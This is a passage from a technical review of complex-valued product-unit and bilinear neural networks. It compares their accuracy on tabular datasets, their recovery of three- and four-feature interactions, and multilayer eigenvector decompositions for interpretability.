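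The accuracy advantage of the complex-valued product units varied by dataset. They had the lowest average error on four of six datasets, but their error was 13.6 percent lower than the MLP's on building energy use and less than 1 percent lower on California housing. On concrete strength they had the highest error of the five networks, 5.58 compared with 5.38 for the residual MLP, although they did best when trained on only 31 rows. The ordinary MLP was best on yacht resistance. The complex-valued product units also took 2 to 2.5 times as long as the MLP to make predictions.

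### Products of three and four features

Li and colleagues' harder test used the target x₁x₂x₃ + x₄x₅x₆x₇ plus a little noise, with 20 irrelevant features. Nine of the 351 feature pairs interact. The complex-valued product-unit network ranked these nine above all the others in each of 15 repetitions (three training runs, each with five samples of rows). Its error was 0.080, against 0.135 for the MLP and 0.138 for the complex-valued MLP.

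The other networks, including the one with real-valued product units, ranked only three of the nine pairs in their top nine. They probably learned the product of three features but missed the product of four. The three-way product contains three pairs, and leaving out the four-way product would by itself cause an error of 0.11. On an easier target, x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, all four networks found both pairs every time, so an MLP does not need built-in multiplication to learn simple products.

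Even finding all nine pairs does not identify the products, because x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ has the same interacting pairs as x₁x₂x₃. Li and colleagues leave recovering complete sets of three or more interacting features to future work.

### Products of hidden values

The weights of a multiplicative network are easiest to read when it has a single layer, but a single layer limits what the network can represent. A bilinear layer on raw columns produces only products of two columns. A second layer produces products of up to four, and a third up to eight, so a matrix of column pairs can no longer describe the function.

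Pearce and colleagues extend the decomposition to several layers by working backwards from the output. They split the last layer into eigenvectors, treat each one as an output of the layer before, and split that layer the same way. With 300 hidden values, two layers can give up to 300 × 300 = 90,000 first-layer eigenvectors for each output. In a two-layer network for handwritten digits, usually only one positive and one negative eigenvector of the second layer stood out, which kept the analysis manageable. But the number of eigenvectors grows exponentially with depth, and the researchers think the full decomposition is unlikely to be useful for very large models or models with attention.

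In a deeper network, a product also no longer shows which two columns interact. If one layer computes a + b and a − b from columns a and b, and the next layer multiplies them, the result is a² − b², in which a and b do not interact even though both multiplied values contain them. Conversely, squaring the single hidden value a + b does create an interaction, because the result includes the term 2ab.

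Attempts to add multiplication after training face the same difficulty. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) describes a network's hidden values with polynomials whose geometry an analyst can read from the autoencoder's weights. These polynomials describe hidden values rather than the table's columns, and the paper leaves to future work whether removing one would change the network's behaviour.

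In Li and colleagues' network, weighted sums mix the columns before the product units multiply anything, so the exponents do not give an interaction map. The researchers therefore calculated all their maps from the network's outputs, using the same four-point contrasts for the product units as for the MLPs.
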